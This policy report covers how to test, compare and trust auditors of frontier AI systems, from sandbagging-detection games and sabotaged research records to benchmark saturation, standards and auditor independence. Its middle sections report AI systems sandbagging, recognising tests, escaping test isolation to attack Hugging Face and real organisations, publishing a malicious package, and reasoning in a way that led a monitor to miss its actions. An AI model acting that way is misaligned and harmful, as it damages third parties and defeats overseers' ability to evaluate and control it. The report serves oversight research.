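*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran with two partners to test auditors on five models. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning that they hid their real ability during tests. The other three were sound but had harmless oddities. An audit team of three or four people had 160 hours of work between them to identify the sandbaggers. They could read test transcripts, prompt the models freely, and use simple detectors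 trained on the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly, and most of their errors were false alarms. They flagged all three sound models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

The team then had another 80 hours and was allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out a sandbagger's full ability, and the team caught the one it had missed. But training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. A proficiency test should therefore give auditors the same access they would have in a real audit, because passing with permission to train the model is weak evidence that an auditor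 can do the job through a chat window.

Auditors also have to judge research records, because a developer's claim about a safeguard usually rests on experiments by its own staff or its own AI agents. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher carry out ten safety experiments honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach wrong conclusions. Twenty-five auditors of varying experience carried out 104 audits of these records. They had 90 minutes of working time for each record, with access to the code, the logs, the final report, two AI-written audits, and any AI assistant available at the start of June 2026. They could also rerun the experiments with unlimited computing power.

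The auditors' median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. When one audit of each kind was picked at random, the sabotaged record had the higher estimate 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The auditors fully explained a given piece of sabotage in only 17% of the cases where they could have. Four of the five auditors of one record fully identified a major flaw, but all five missed two other major flaws.

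Shenoy and colleagues think people with more safety research experience might do significantly better. Nobody can tell from a CV whether a particular auditor would do better, which is a good reason to test them.

Adding auditors raised the average score, which gives half credit for a partial diagnosis. It rose from 22% to 34% when the researchers counted the better of two audits for each flaw, and to 47% when they pooled all three to six audits of a record. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of pooling, since they assume that someone can tell the right diagnosis from the wrong ones.

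The best AI systems probably did better than the people. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the sabotage and ranked sabotaged records above honest ones 73% of the time, although it couldn't run experiments. Audit teams already hand much of their analysis to AI agents, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face break-in, so it makes sense to test the whole team with the software it would use on a real audit.

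### How many cases, and why some must be sound

A tester grading auditors has to choose a number of cases and a pass mark. Suppose there are 10 flawed models and the pass mark is 8. An auditor with an 80% chance of finding each flaw will pass 68% of the time, while one with a 50% chance will pass 5% of the time.

If an auditor tests n models, has a chance p of finding the flaw in each, and must find at least m flaws to pass, its chance of passing is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k) for every k from m to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k models out of n.

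| Test | Auditor who finds 80% of flaws passes | Auditor who finds 50% of flaws passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed models, pass mark 8 | 68% | 5% |
| 10 flawed models, pass mark 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 30 flawed models, pass mark 21 | 94% | 2% |

The 10-model test with a pass mark of 8 fails most weak auditors, but it also fails almost a third of the good ones. Lowering the pass mark lets more good auditors pass, but also more weak ones. Only a longer test reduces both errors at once.

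The formula assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, but the AuditBench results show that they aren't. An auditor who catches every security flaw and no behavioural ones would score the same 50% as one who catches half of each, but a buyer should use them for different jobs. So the tester should publish a score for each kind of flaw, which the buyer can compare with the list of things that must be true for the audit's claim to hold.

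A pass mark also means little unless the reader knows how hard the cases were. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to catch, and no human or AI auditor even partially identified the two rated hardest. A test builder can therefore make a test that everybody fails or one that everybody passes. The remedy, which laboratories already use, is to give all participants the same cases and publish the whole group's results.

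An auditor could get full marks on any of the tests in the table by reporting a flaw in every model without looking, because all the models are flawed. The sabotage study shows that this is a practical problem. If its auditors had called a record sabotaged whenever their suspicion reached 30%, they would have caught 82% of the sabotaged records but wrongly flagged 73% of the honest ones. On a test of 10 flawed cases with a pass mark of 8, an auditor with an 82% catch rate would pass about 74% of the time, slightly more often than the good auditor in the table.

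If the tester adds 10 sound cases and allows at most two false alarms, the suspicious auditor's chance of passing falls below one in a thousand. An auditor who finds 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound cases still passes 63% of the time. The scoring rule in the sandbagging game was similar. To win, the audit team had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any sound model, and support its accusations with evidence the referee could follow. AuditBench contains no sound models, so it measures how well an auditor searches but not how often the auditor would accuse a sound model.

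False alarms matter even more outside the test, where serious flaws are presumably rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that if 1 record in 100 were sabotaged and their auditors' error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of the records flagged at 50% suspicion would really be sabotaged. A developer would have to investigate about 60 accusations to find a true one, and would probably start ignoring them before then.

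Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many clean cases. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a provider of verification tools that tested its own product on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. That's a good result, but 60 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of almost 5%. The provider also ran the test itself, although it lets outsiders rerun a sample of the checks. The study didn't cover audits of AI agents.

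### Objections to planted flaws

A planted flaw may not behave like one that arises by accident. Anthropic concedes this about its own test models, and researchers disagree about whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models are easier to audit than naturally flawed ones, because narrow training leaves traces that tools can detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that theirs may be harder, because a model that had worked out for itself when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning. So we can't treat a score on planted flaws as the share of natural flaws an auditor would find. The score is better evidence for comparing auditors, provided that auditors who are better at finding planted flaws also tend to be better at finding natural ones. That seems likely, but nobody has shown it yet.

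Results from TrojAI are somewhat encouraging. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop backdoor-like weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and that some methods built for planted backdoors also helped find these weaknesses. Testers could also use natural flaws directly. Developers find and fix problems before release, and an old version of a model whose problem never became public would make an excellent test case if the developer were willing to lend it.

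Auditors can also train for the test. NIST warns on its leaderboard page that a detector's score applies only to the dataset on which it was measured and doesn't indicate general quality. Reese and colleagues support this warning, reporting that techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models and that teams needed a great deal of work to move from one to the other. Anthropic tested its agent on the same game it had used to develop it, and says the results may therefore be unrepresentative. A tester can limit the problem by adding new kinds of flaw every round without announcing them. Some cramming would do no harm, because an auditor who studies many kinds of hidden flaw for a test still learns about them.

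Leaks are harder to deal with. People who know the answer to a game can't be tested on it again, and once a case is published, it no longer works as a test for anyone. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their models, so auditors can practice on them, but they can't be used as a secret exam. Cases can also leak into the AI tools that auditors use if a developer trains a new model on text that describes the cases. Brundage and colleagues suggest putting unique marker text into test materials so that someone can later check whether a model has learned it.

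Testing auditors on known cases also takes a lot of time. The audit team in the sandbagging game spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours on each. At that rate, a test with 30 flawed and 30 sound models would take 2,880 hours, about a year and a half of one person's working time, not counting the work of building the models. No audit firm would accept a test that long. Ninety-minute cases like those in the sabotage study would bring the total for 60 cases down to 90 hours, but they would only show how well auditors do in a quick look, and a real audit of a frontier developer takes weeks or months.

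AI agents are much cheaper to test than people because they can face the same case hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts. A realistic scheme would probably test an auditor's software on many cases and its people on a few, and combine the people's results over several years. It would also copy the laboratories by giving every auditor the same new cases in the same week and retiring them afterwards. Sharing the cases spreads the cost of building them, and retiring them quickly leaves little time for leaks. A government that wanted to require auditors to pass such a test before practising would still have to decide who pays for it.

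### Several testers, one model

Testers can learn from sending the same model to several auditors even when nobody knows the right answer. Government AI institutes have done this three times. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, on the same primary-school maths problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three showed it eight worked examples first and let it reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

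The institutes then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how much text the model could produce and in how their software extracted the final answer. After the fix, Singapore's figure was 96.2%. More than half of the wrong answers in its first result had come from the measurement rather than the model, which a reader could not have known from that result alone.

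On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the British institute scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean at 77.5 and the American at 82.7, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The American team had let the model reason before answering and had worked harder on its instructions. If the test had measured the ability to help build weapons, the institute that made the least effort would have reported the model as safest. An evaluator's report, like any report that compares two models, should therefore say how hard the testers tried to get the best performance from the model.

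*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a second exercise, which looked at whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists several ways such tests can mislead. In the cybersecurity part, the two models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks by another route, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the two AI graders disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages.

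These exercises differ from proficiency tests because agreement doesn't prove that anybody is right. Three institutes that had copied the same faulty scoring script would have agreed perfectly. The network wanted to improve methods, not to rank its members. The exercises do show how much results can vary between evaluators. If competent government teams can differ by five to ten points on simple public tests, a single evaluator's claim that a model scored 4% below a danger threshold needs a good explanation of how the evaluator measured it.

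### Reading a track record

Most buyers can't arrange a proficiency test, so they have to judge an auditor by its past work. At present, though, they mostly choose by name. Clients can read auditors' impressive LinkedIn profiles, says Shea Brown of the assurance firm BABL AI in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, "but have they ever really done any of this?" Large companies tend to call one of a handful of recognised evaluators. That is reasonable for the company, but it gives able newcomers no way to enter the market and doesn't show whether the well-known firm's recent audits were any good.

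Published methods are the easiest thing to check. A useful report gives the exact model version, the instructions, the number of attempts, the limits on time and text, the tools and the scoring rule, since the joint exercises showed that choices like these can change a result. It also includes how many failures the test environment may have caused and whether people or an AI did the grading. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, so that readers can compare the plan with the report and notice if a test was left out. Some details have to stay secret, for instance in tests on biological weapons. In that case, another auditor with access to the full report should be able to repeat the main steps.

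An auditor's results are more credible if someone else has repeated them. For an auditor with a short history, one result that an unfriendly competitor has reproduced is better evidence of expertise than a page of client testimonials. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. Brundage and colleagues also propose that watchdogs measure whether auditors given the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

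Admitted errors count in an auditor's favour, within reason. Singapore's institute let the network publish its old figure beside the corrected one, and UK AISI published a detailed account of its own team getting four models out of five wrong. Both now have public evidence that they check their work and report what they find. An auditor with 30 reports and no corrections may be exceptionally careful, but more likely nobody has checked them. A buyer should give little credit for a corrected typo and much more for a changed conclusion, especially if the auditor found the mistake itself.

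Predictions are the most demanding part of a track record because the auditor can't adjust them afterwards. Catastrophes are too rare to score, but an audit report contains many smaller claims that users and attackers will test within months, for example that a filter will withstand skilled attackers for a given number of hours. If the auditor attaches a probability to such a claim, anyone can grade it with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a prediction of 50% always scores 0.25. Lower is better, so an auditor who averages below 0.25 over many predictions has done better than someone who always says 50%.

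An auditor's score needs to be compared with other people's scores on the same questions, because some questions are hard. When Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the results of six safety experiments before running them, about 40% of the answers were fully right, and leading AI models did about as well. An auditor with a similar record on similar questions would be ordinary rather than incompetent.

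Auditors most often advertise a long list of clients and clean reports, which is the weakest evidence of their expertise. In the invented example at the start of this report, where half of all systems had a serious flaw, the careful auditor passed 60% of systems and the careless one 95%. The chance of ten clean reports in a row is 0.6% for the careful auditor and 60% for the careless one, so the careless auditor is about 99 times more likely to produce an unbroken run. If only 1% of systems are flawed, the chances are 92% for the careful auditor and 99% for the careless one, and the buyer can learn almost nothing from the run.

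A buyer can learn much more by asking how many of the auditor's past audits found a serious problem, how many of those problems the developer confirmed, and which problems the auditor missed that were discovered later. An auditor that approves systems without examining them can produce any number of clean reports, but it will struggle to name a flaw that the developer didn't know about and then had to fix.

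## Keeping expertise current as methods change

A good score on known cases shows what an auditor could do on the day of the test. Some of the skills it tested will stay useful for the auditor's whole career, but others may be of little use when the next generation of models comes out.

### What ages slowly and what ages fast

An auditor who learned thirty years ago to trace a log entry back to the machine that produced it can still use that skill. Experimental design and statistics are also still useful, since a test without a proper comparison is still weak evidence. Professional scepticism, the habit of asking for evidence when a client offers assurances, predates computers and still applies.

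Test sets go out of date much sooner, because models master them or learn to recognise them. Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also go out of date quickly, since instructions that helped last year's model may hold back this year's. Risk thresholds shift too. If a developer defines a dangerous model as one that helps a novice more than a search engine could, someone has to repeat the comparison whenever search engines improve.

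A sensible scheme would examine people once on the slow skills and re-check the fast ones often:

| Part of the work | Why it goes out of date | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Handling evidence, experimental design, statistics | It hardly does | Once, by exam and supervised work |
| Professional scepticism | The principle lasts, but people get comfortable with clients | Every few years, by inspecting finished audits |
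| Drawing out a model's abilities | New kinds of model and new tools | Every year, on new cases with known answers |
| Test sets | Models master or recognise them | Before every audit |
| Containing a model under test | Models find new ways out | Before every test |
| Risk thresholds | Models and attackers' other tools improve | At least once a year |

A single certificate for all of these skills would need a single renewal period, and no period would suit every skill. A long one would let evaluators keep using three-year-old methods, while a shorter one would require experienced lead auditors to prove repeatedly that they can sample records.

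### How fast tests wear out

The research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 the technology news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Tests of dangerous abilities can become saturated too. If a model fails 95% of the tasks in such a test, an evaluator can treat the result as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Once a model passes nearly all of them, the evaluator knows that it has the ability but not how strong that ability is.

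*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation across 60 language benchmarks. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, treating a test with n questions as if it had only √n so that very large tests don't dominate. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division, and it approaches 1 as the top models become impossible to tell apart. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%. On a test with 400 questions, the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. On a test with 10,000 questions, it is 0.48 because the standard error is smaller.

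Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors in a joint analysis. Secrecy didn't seem to help, though only four of the benchmarks were private. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a test set still works just because it hasn't leaked. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that a correctly calculated score can still lose its meaning over time.

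It is less clear that tests now become outdated faster than they used to. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) puts a benchmark's useful life at months, compared with years in early deep learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the question as open because answering it would require an agreed definition of a useful test and dated score histories. FrontierMath is also a single, dramatic case. Auditors can leave the general question open and check whether the particular test still separates strong models from weak ones.

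A test can also stop working while its scores still look informative, if models recognise it and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, these figures don't show that models notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do. Li and colleagues also couldn't check whether the models answered honestly.

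The study also shows how a measurement method can fail to carry over to a new model. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, they detected noticeably more awareness in some models and hardly any more in GPT-5.4. Nobody could have known in advance which models the old questions suited, so evaluators have to validate a method again whenever a new model comes out.

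### The test failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large set of hacking exercises on AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an exercise that was impossible to solve, which the designers hadn't intended. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a hacking exercise has a solution.

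OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests, and the company later found a fourth incident. One outside evaluation partner had built all the exercises involved. Its instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the same model took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

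Experienced testers ran these exercises, and several of their usual safeguards failed together. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing did not anticipate the incidents. It had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of being real. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the batch containing the fourth incident. Its first explanation was also wrong, or at least too generous. In July it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

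One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews records after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Traditional auditing skills would have prevented some of these problems. A sceptical auditor checks that a test computer is cut off from the internet rather than relying on a document that says so. A good experimenter checks that a task has a solution before drawing conclusions from failures. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed, a mistake a financial auditor would recognise at once. But other lessons were new, and training in evidence would not have taught an auditor, for example,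 that a model's reasoning can persuade a monitor not to raise the alarm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company's first disclosure, set out practices for everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Evaluators should verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor the runs live. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a false description can lead a model to doubt that anything it sees is real. Anthropic expects to keep revising this guidance.

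The new tests also have limits. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake, so Anthropic is unsure how much of the improvement would carry over to a real network.

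### Standards that change over years

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, came out in December 2023. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that certify companies against it, followed in July 2025. ISO's national members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw each standard at least once every five years. ISO can act sooner, but on the ordinary schedule the first reviews are due by December 2028 and July 2030. By comparison, the FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark, which also launched in July 2025, reached saturation in 14 months.

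Adopting a revision also takes time. ISO replaced the 2013 edition of its information security standard in 2022, and certified companies then had three years to switch.

Slow revision does little harm when a standard covers matters that rarely change, such as who in a company is responsible for risk or how long it keeps records, but it does harm when the standard requires a method that will soon be outdated. For example, if a 2025 standard had required evaluators to tell every model that it had no internet access, an evaluator following Anthropic's current advice would violate it, while one using that riskier wording would comply.

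Brundage and colleagues propose "durable goals but evolving practices" as the solution. One document, rarely changed, would state what an audit has to establish, for instance that the model under test could not reach outside systems. A second, easier to change, would list the current ways to establish it. They acknowledge that if the practices are too flexible, developers can shop around for a convenient opinion and auditors can cut corners. The goals therefore have to be specific enough for an inspector to say that an audit missed them.

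### What "best practice" can mean

An auditor who claims to follow best practice may mean that most auditors use a method, that the most respected groups use it, or that someone has shown it works. In a settled field, these mostly coincide. Frontier AI auditing has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria, so an honest auditor has to say which they mean.

An auditor can honestly say that most auditors use a method only if someone has counted, for example by finding that 14 of the 20 assessments published this year used the same type of test. Such a count shows that the auditor wasn't unusually careless, which may matter in court, but it is weak evidence of whether the test finds faults. Anthropic concedes that before July 2026 it relied largely on a single layer of defence in these exercises, the configuration of the test environment. If most other evaluators did the same,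 an auditor could truthfully have called that common practice a month before evaluators learned that it was inadequate.

If an auditor says "the leading groups do this", readers can check the claim against what the auditor did once the auditor names the group, the document and the date, for example "we followed the containment practices that Anthropic published on 31 August 2026". The claim is still only about compliance with those practices, and the leading groups change their minds about which practices to use.

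"This has been shown to work" is the most useful claim an auditor can make about a method and the hardest to support. The auditor has to cite a trial, the models tested and the error rate. Li and colleagues could write that their chosen questions separated tests from real use on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 91% ranking accuracy, measured on records they had not used to choose the questions. That result would not support the same claim about next year's model. Few auditing methods have evidence this good, and many did badly in the trials with planted flaws and sabotaged research.

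Several kinds of organisation want to decide what counts as best practice. Developers see failures first and hold the records, and they are already writing rules. Anthropic asked its testing partners to commit to its list, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, has described how its member firms handle outside assessments. The drawback is that these are the companies auditors are supposed to check. Auditors have also begun to write rules. AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, covers matters such as disclosing who did the evaluation, what access they had and what they could not publish. Those rules should stay useful as methods change because they don't prescribe a particular test.

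In 2025 TechNet, a technology industry group, urged California to build on ISO and its American counterpart, ANSI. That would bring established procedures and international recognition, but it would be slower. Others would have governments set the goals and leave the methods to experts. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that a state set acceptable levels of risk while recognised auditors write the technical criteria and "constantly evolve" them. Fathom hoped to become one of these auditors, so it might hold the power it was proposing.

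*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the "evidence dilemma" behind these disputes. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency lets developers design their own risk practices and tasks government bodies with verifying the developers' claims, partly to collect evidence for later rules.

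Each of these bodies could reasonably do some of the work. A state has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, a standards body is well placed to decide what every report must disclose, and evaluators know the current methods best. But a method doesn't work just because one of them approves it, so whoever writes the criteria will need results from trials in which the right answers are known.

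### Expiry, re-qualification and revocation

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 contained the most explicit plan for dealing with outdated auditors. It would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May 2025 bill would have ended an auditor's status after three years, and the auditor could then reapply. The Attorney General could have revoked that status earlier if the "evolution of technology" had made the auditor's methods obsolete, even if the auditor had followed its plan. Each auditor would also have had to specify how long its certificates lasted and which technical changes to a model required a new one. The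 version that became law in 2026 differs in important ways, but these provisions are still a useful model for anyone writing admission criteria.

Expiry dates on audits stop people from relying on old conclusions, but a date alone is crude because a model can change the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose tying each conclusion to conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings, and downgrading the conclusion automatically when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of live systems continuously.

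The cost of repeating audits depends on what counts as a change. Even a limited audit costs an estimated $300,000 or more, so a developer that released six models a year and needed a full audit of each would pay at least $1.8 million. The developer might also delay a safety fix to avoid losing its certificate. Re-checking only the claims that a change affects would be cheaper, but researchers haven't agreed on how large a change must be to matter.

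**Re-qualification** applies the same idea to people. Sixty new 90-minute cases each year would take about 5% of one person's working time. This would be a small burden for a large firm but a greater one for a six-person evaluator, where the same few experts might also be needed to build the cases. A regulator could reduce the burden by testing only the skills that go out of date quickly and by accepting recent results from a shared trial. Continuing education is less of a burden, but attending a course on new methods doesn't show that the auditor can use them.

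**Reviewing criteria regularly** keeps auditors from qualifying on a test that no longer measures anything. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. An agency could adopt a similar rule and drop a test once the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart, or once the models can easily recognise it. *EvalSafetyGap* lists curation, adoption and standardisation as burdens of replacing a test. Old and new results are also hard to compare, so it helps to run both tests on the same models for a while.

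Revocation for obsolete methods is the strongest remedy and the hardest to administer. A three-year term would have been too long to catch a method that failed after 14 months, so SB 813 depended on the Attorney General noticing the failure. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) found no provision for how the Attorney General would monitor auditors, apart from reading their annual reports and self-audits. Several groups doubted that the office had the technical knowledge to judge an auditor's plan. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "viability and rigor" lacked objective criteria, and "obsolete" lacks them too.

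The bill also barred the Attorney General from modifying a plan. If an auditor's methods were slipping, the office could have asked for changes, but could have enforced the request only through revocation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected only a handful of organisations to qualify, so removing one could have left a serious gap. A coalition of consumer and children's groups also warned that a developer could keep its legal protection even after the state had acted against the auditor that certified it.

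Revocation can also discourage auditors from publishing evidence against their own methods, because that evidence would give the state a reason to remove them. A better rule would give auditors a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to replace a method after credible evidence that it fails, and would penalise only those who kept using it after that period. The rule should also require auditors to tell past clients which conclusions depended on the old method.

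### Putting a date on an audit statement

The cheapest remedy needs no new law. An auditor can number the versions of its methods and state in every report when it did the work, how, and what would make the conclusion out of date. Consider an invented statement of the kind a developer might like to publish:

> We tested the model in line with industry best practice and confirm that it cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own.

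A careful evaluator with the same results could write this:

> Between 2 and 20 November 2026 we tested version 4.2 of the model, with its safeguards switched off, on 40 simulated company networks. Human testers had already broken into all 40, so the tasks are possible. The model had ten attempts at each network, each limited to 12 hours, and did not take control of any network. It might still succeed on up to 7% of similar networks under these conditions (95% confidence). We used version 3 of our published method and confirmed before each run that the model could not reach the internet. When we showed the model one record of our tests and one of ordinary use, it picked out the test 85% of the time, so we cannot rule out that it held back. We did not test it alongside other models or against human defenders. This statement lapses on 20 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model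 or its tools, or if we learn of a technique that gets better results from it.

The word "cannot" is gone because no number of failures could justify it. The 7% comes from the same calculation as the earlier example of a model that failed 50 break-ins in a row. The evaluator counts 40 networks rather than 400 attempts because ten attempts at the same network are not independent. A named method replaces "best practice", so a reader who later hears that version 3 was flawed will know that this result is in doubt.

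A developer may still quote only the words "took control of none". Before anyone knows the results, the auditor should get a contract term requiring any public summary to include the date and the limits. METR did something similar in the Hugging Face investigation, when it agreed with OpenAI at the outset that METR could give a general description of the scope and terms of its work.

Sometimes an auditor has no conclusion it can honestly sign. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model's outputs had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A buyer should count that refusal in the evaluator's favour, since a pass with a few caveats would have been easier to sell.

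## Showing that the auditor is neutral

In October 2026, Rif Saurous, a staff member at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that the developers will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had heard much the same from evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that they feel they have to be careful because they want the developer to let them back in. She asked what they avoid saying as a result.

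An auditor under this kind of pressure can skew a report without lying. It can choose an easier question, soften a sentence, or leave out a suspicion it could have investigated, and the report will still look normal. Readers can rarely tell that a finding is missing, but they can find out who pays the auditor, who gives it access, and where its staff worked before.

### Where the pressure comes from

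| Source of pressure | How it can distort a report | What a reader can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A critical report may cost the auditor next year's contract | One developer supplies much of the auditor's income, or the fee depends on the result |
| Access dependence | The developer can shut out an auditor whose findings it dislikes | The developer alone decides which models, records and staff the auditor sees |
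| Equity and job moves | The auditor's staff gain if the developer does well or hires them | Shares, recent employment, or job talks during the audit |
| Selling advice | The auditor judges a system it helped to build | A consulting or engineering contract with the same developer |
| Writing the standard | The auditor writes rules that its own habits already satisfy | The authors of the standard are also its main users |
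| Prior commitments | The auditor wants a result that supports its public position on AI companies | Its findings all point the same way, or its donors campaign on the issue |

Many specialist evaluators are nonprofits, and their neutrality may depend more on access to models than on fees, which are the usual concern. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI for its current assessment, but OpenAI decides which models it can examine. An evaluator that loses access also loses the material for its next report and a good reason for talented researchers to join, so it is under pressure to stay on good terms with the developer no matter who pays for the work.

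Commitments against AI companies can distort a report as much as commitments in their favour. If an evaluator's donors expect AI to be dangerous, a finding of little danger may disappoint them. Critics have interests too, as Mother Jones disclosed when its article attacking OpenAI's outside assessments noted that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A record of both favourable and unfavourable findings is some reassurance. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo has reported low rates of covert deception in one model and stronger sabotage abilities in another, and in February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

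### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that an auditor's situation affects what it reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants in polluting industries to hire a private auditor from a state-approved firm to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. A lottery assigned 233 plants to new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

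Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit, so the plant could neither choose the auditor nor bargain over its pay. Technicians from engineering colleges then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. The auditors knew about these checks in advance, and in the second year their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians' readings.

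Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

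The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, presumably because they had the most to fear from a regulator that now knew their real emissions.

The experiment can't show which of the changes reduced false reports, because every plant in the treatment group got random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the re-checks at the same time. Perhaps the re-checks would have been enough alone, or perhaps they only worked because auditors no longer had a client to please. The accuracy bonus came later, so comparing the two years shows only what a bonus might add to the other changes. A government that adopted only central payment would have no grounds for expecting an 80% drop in false reports.

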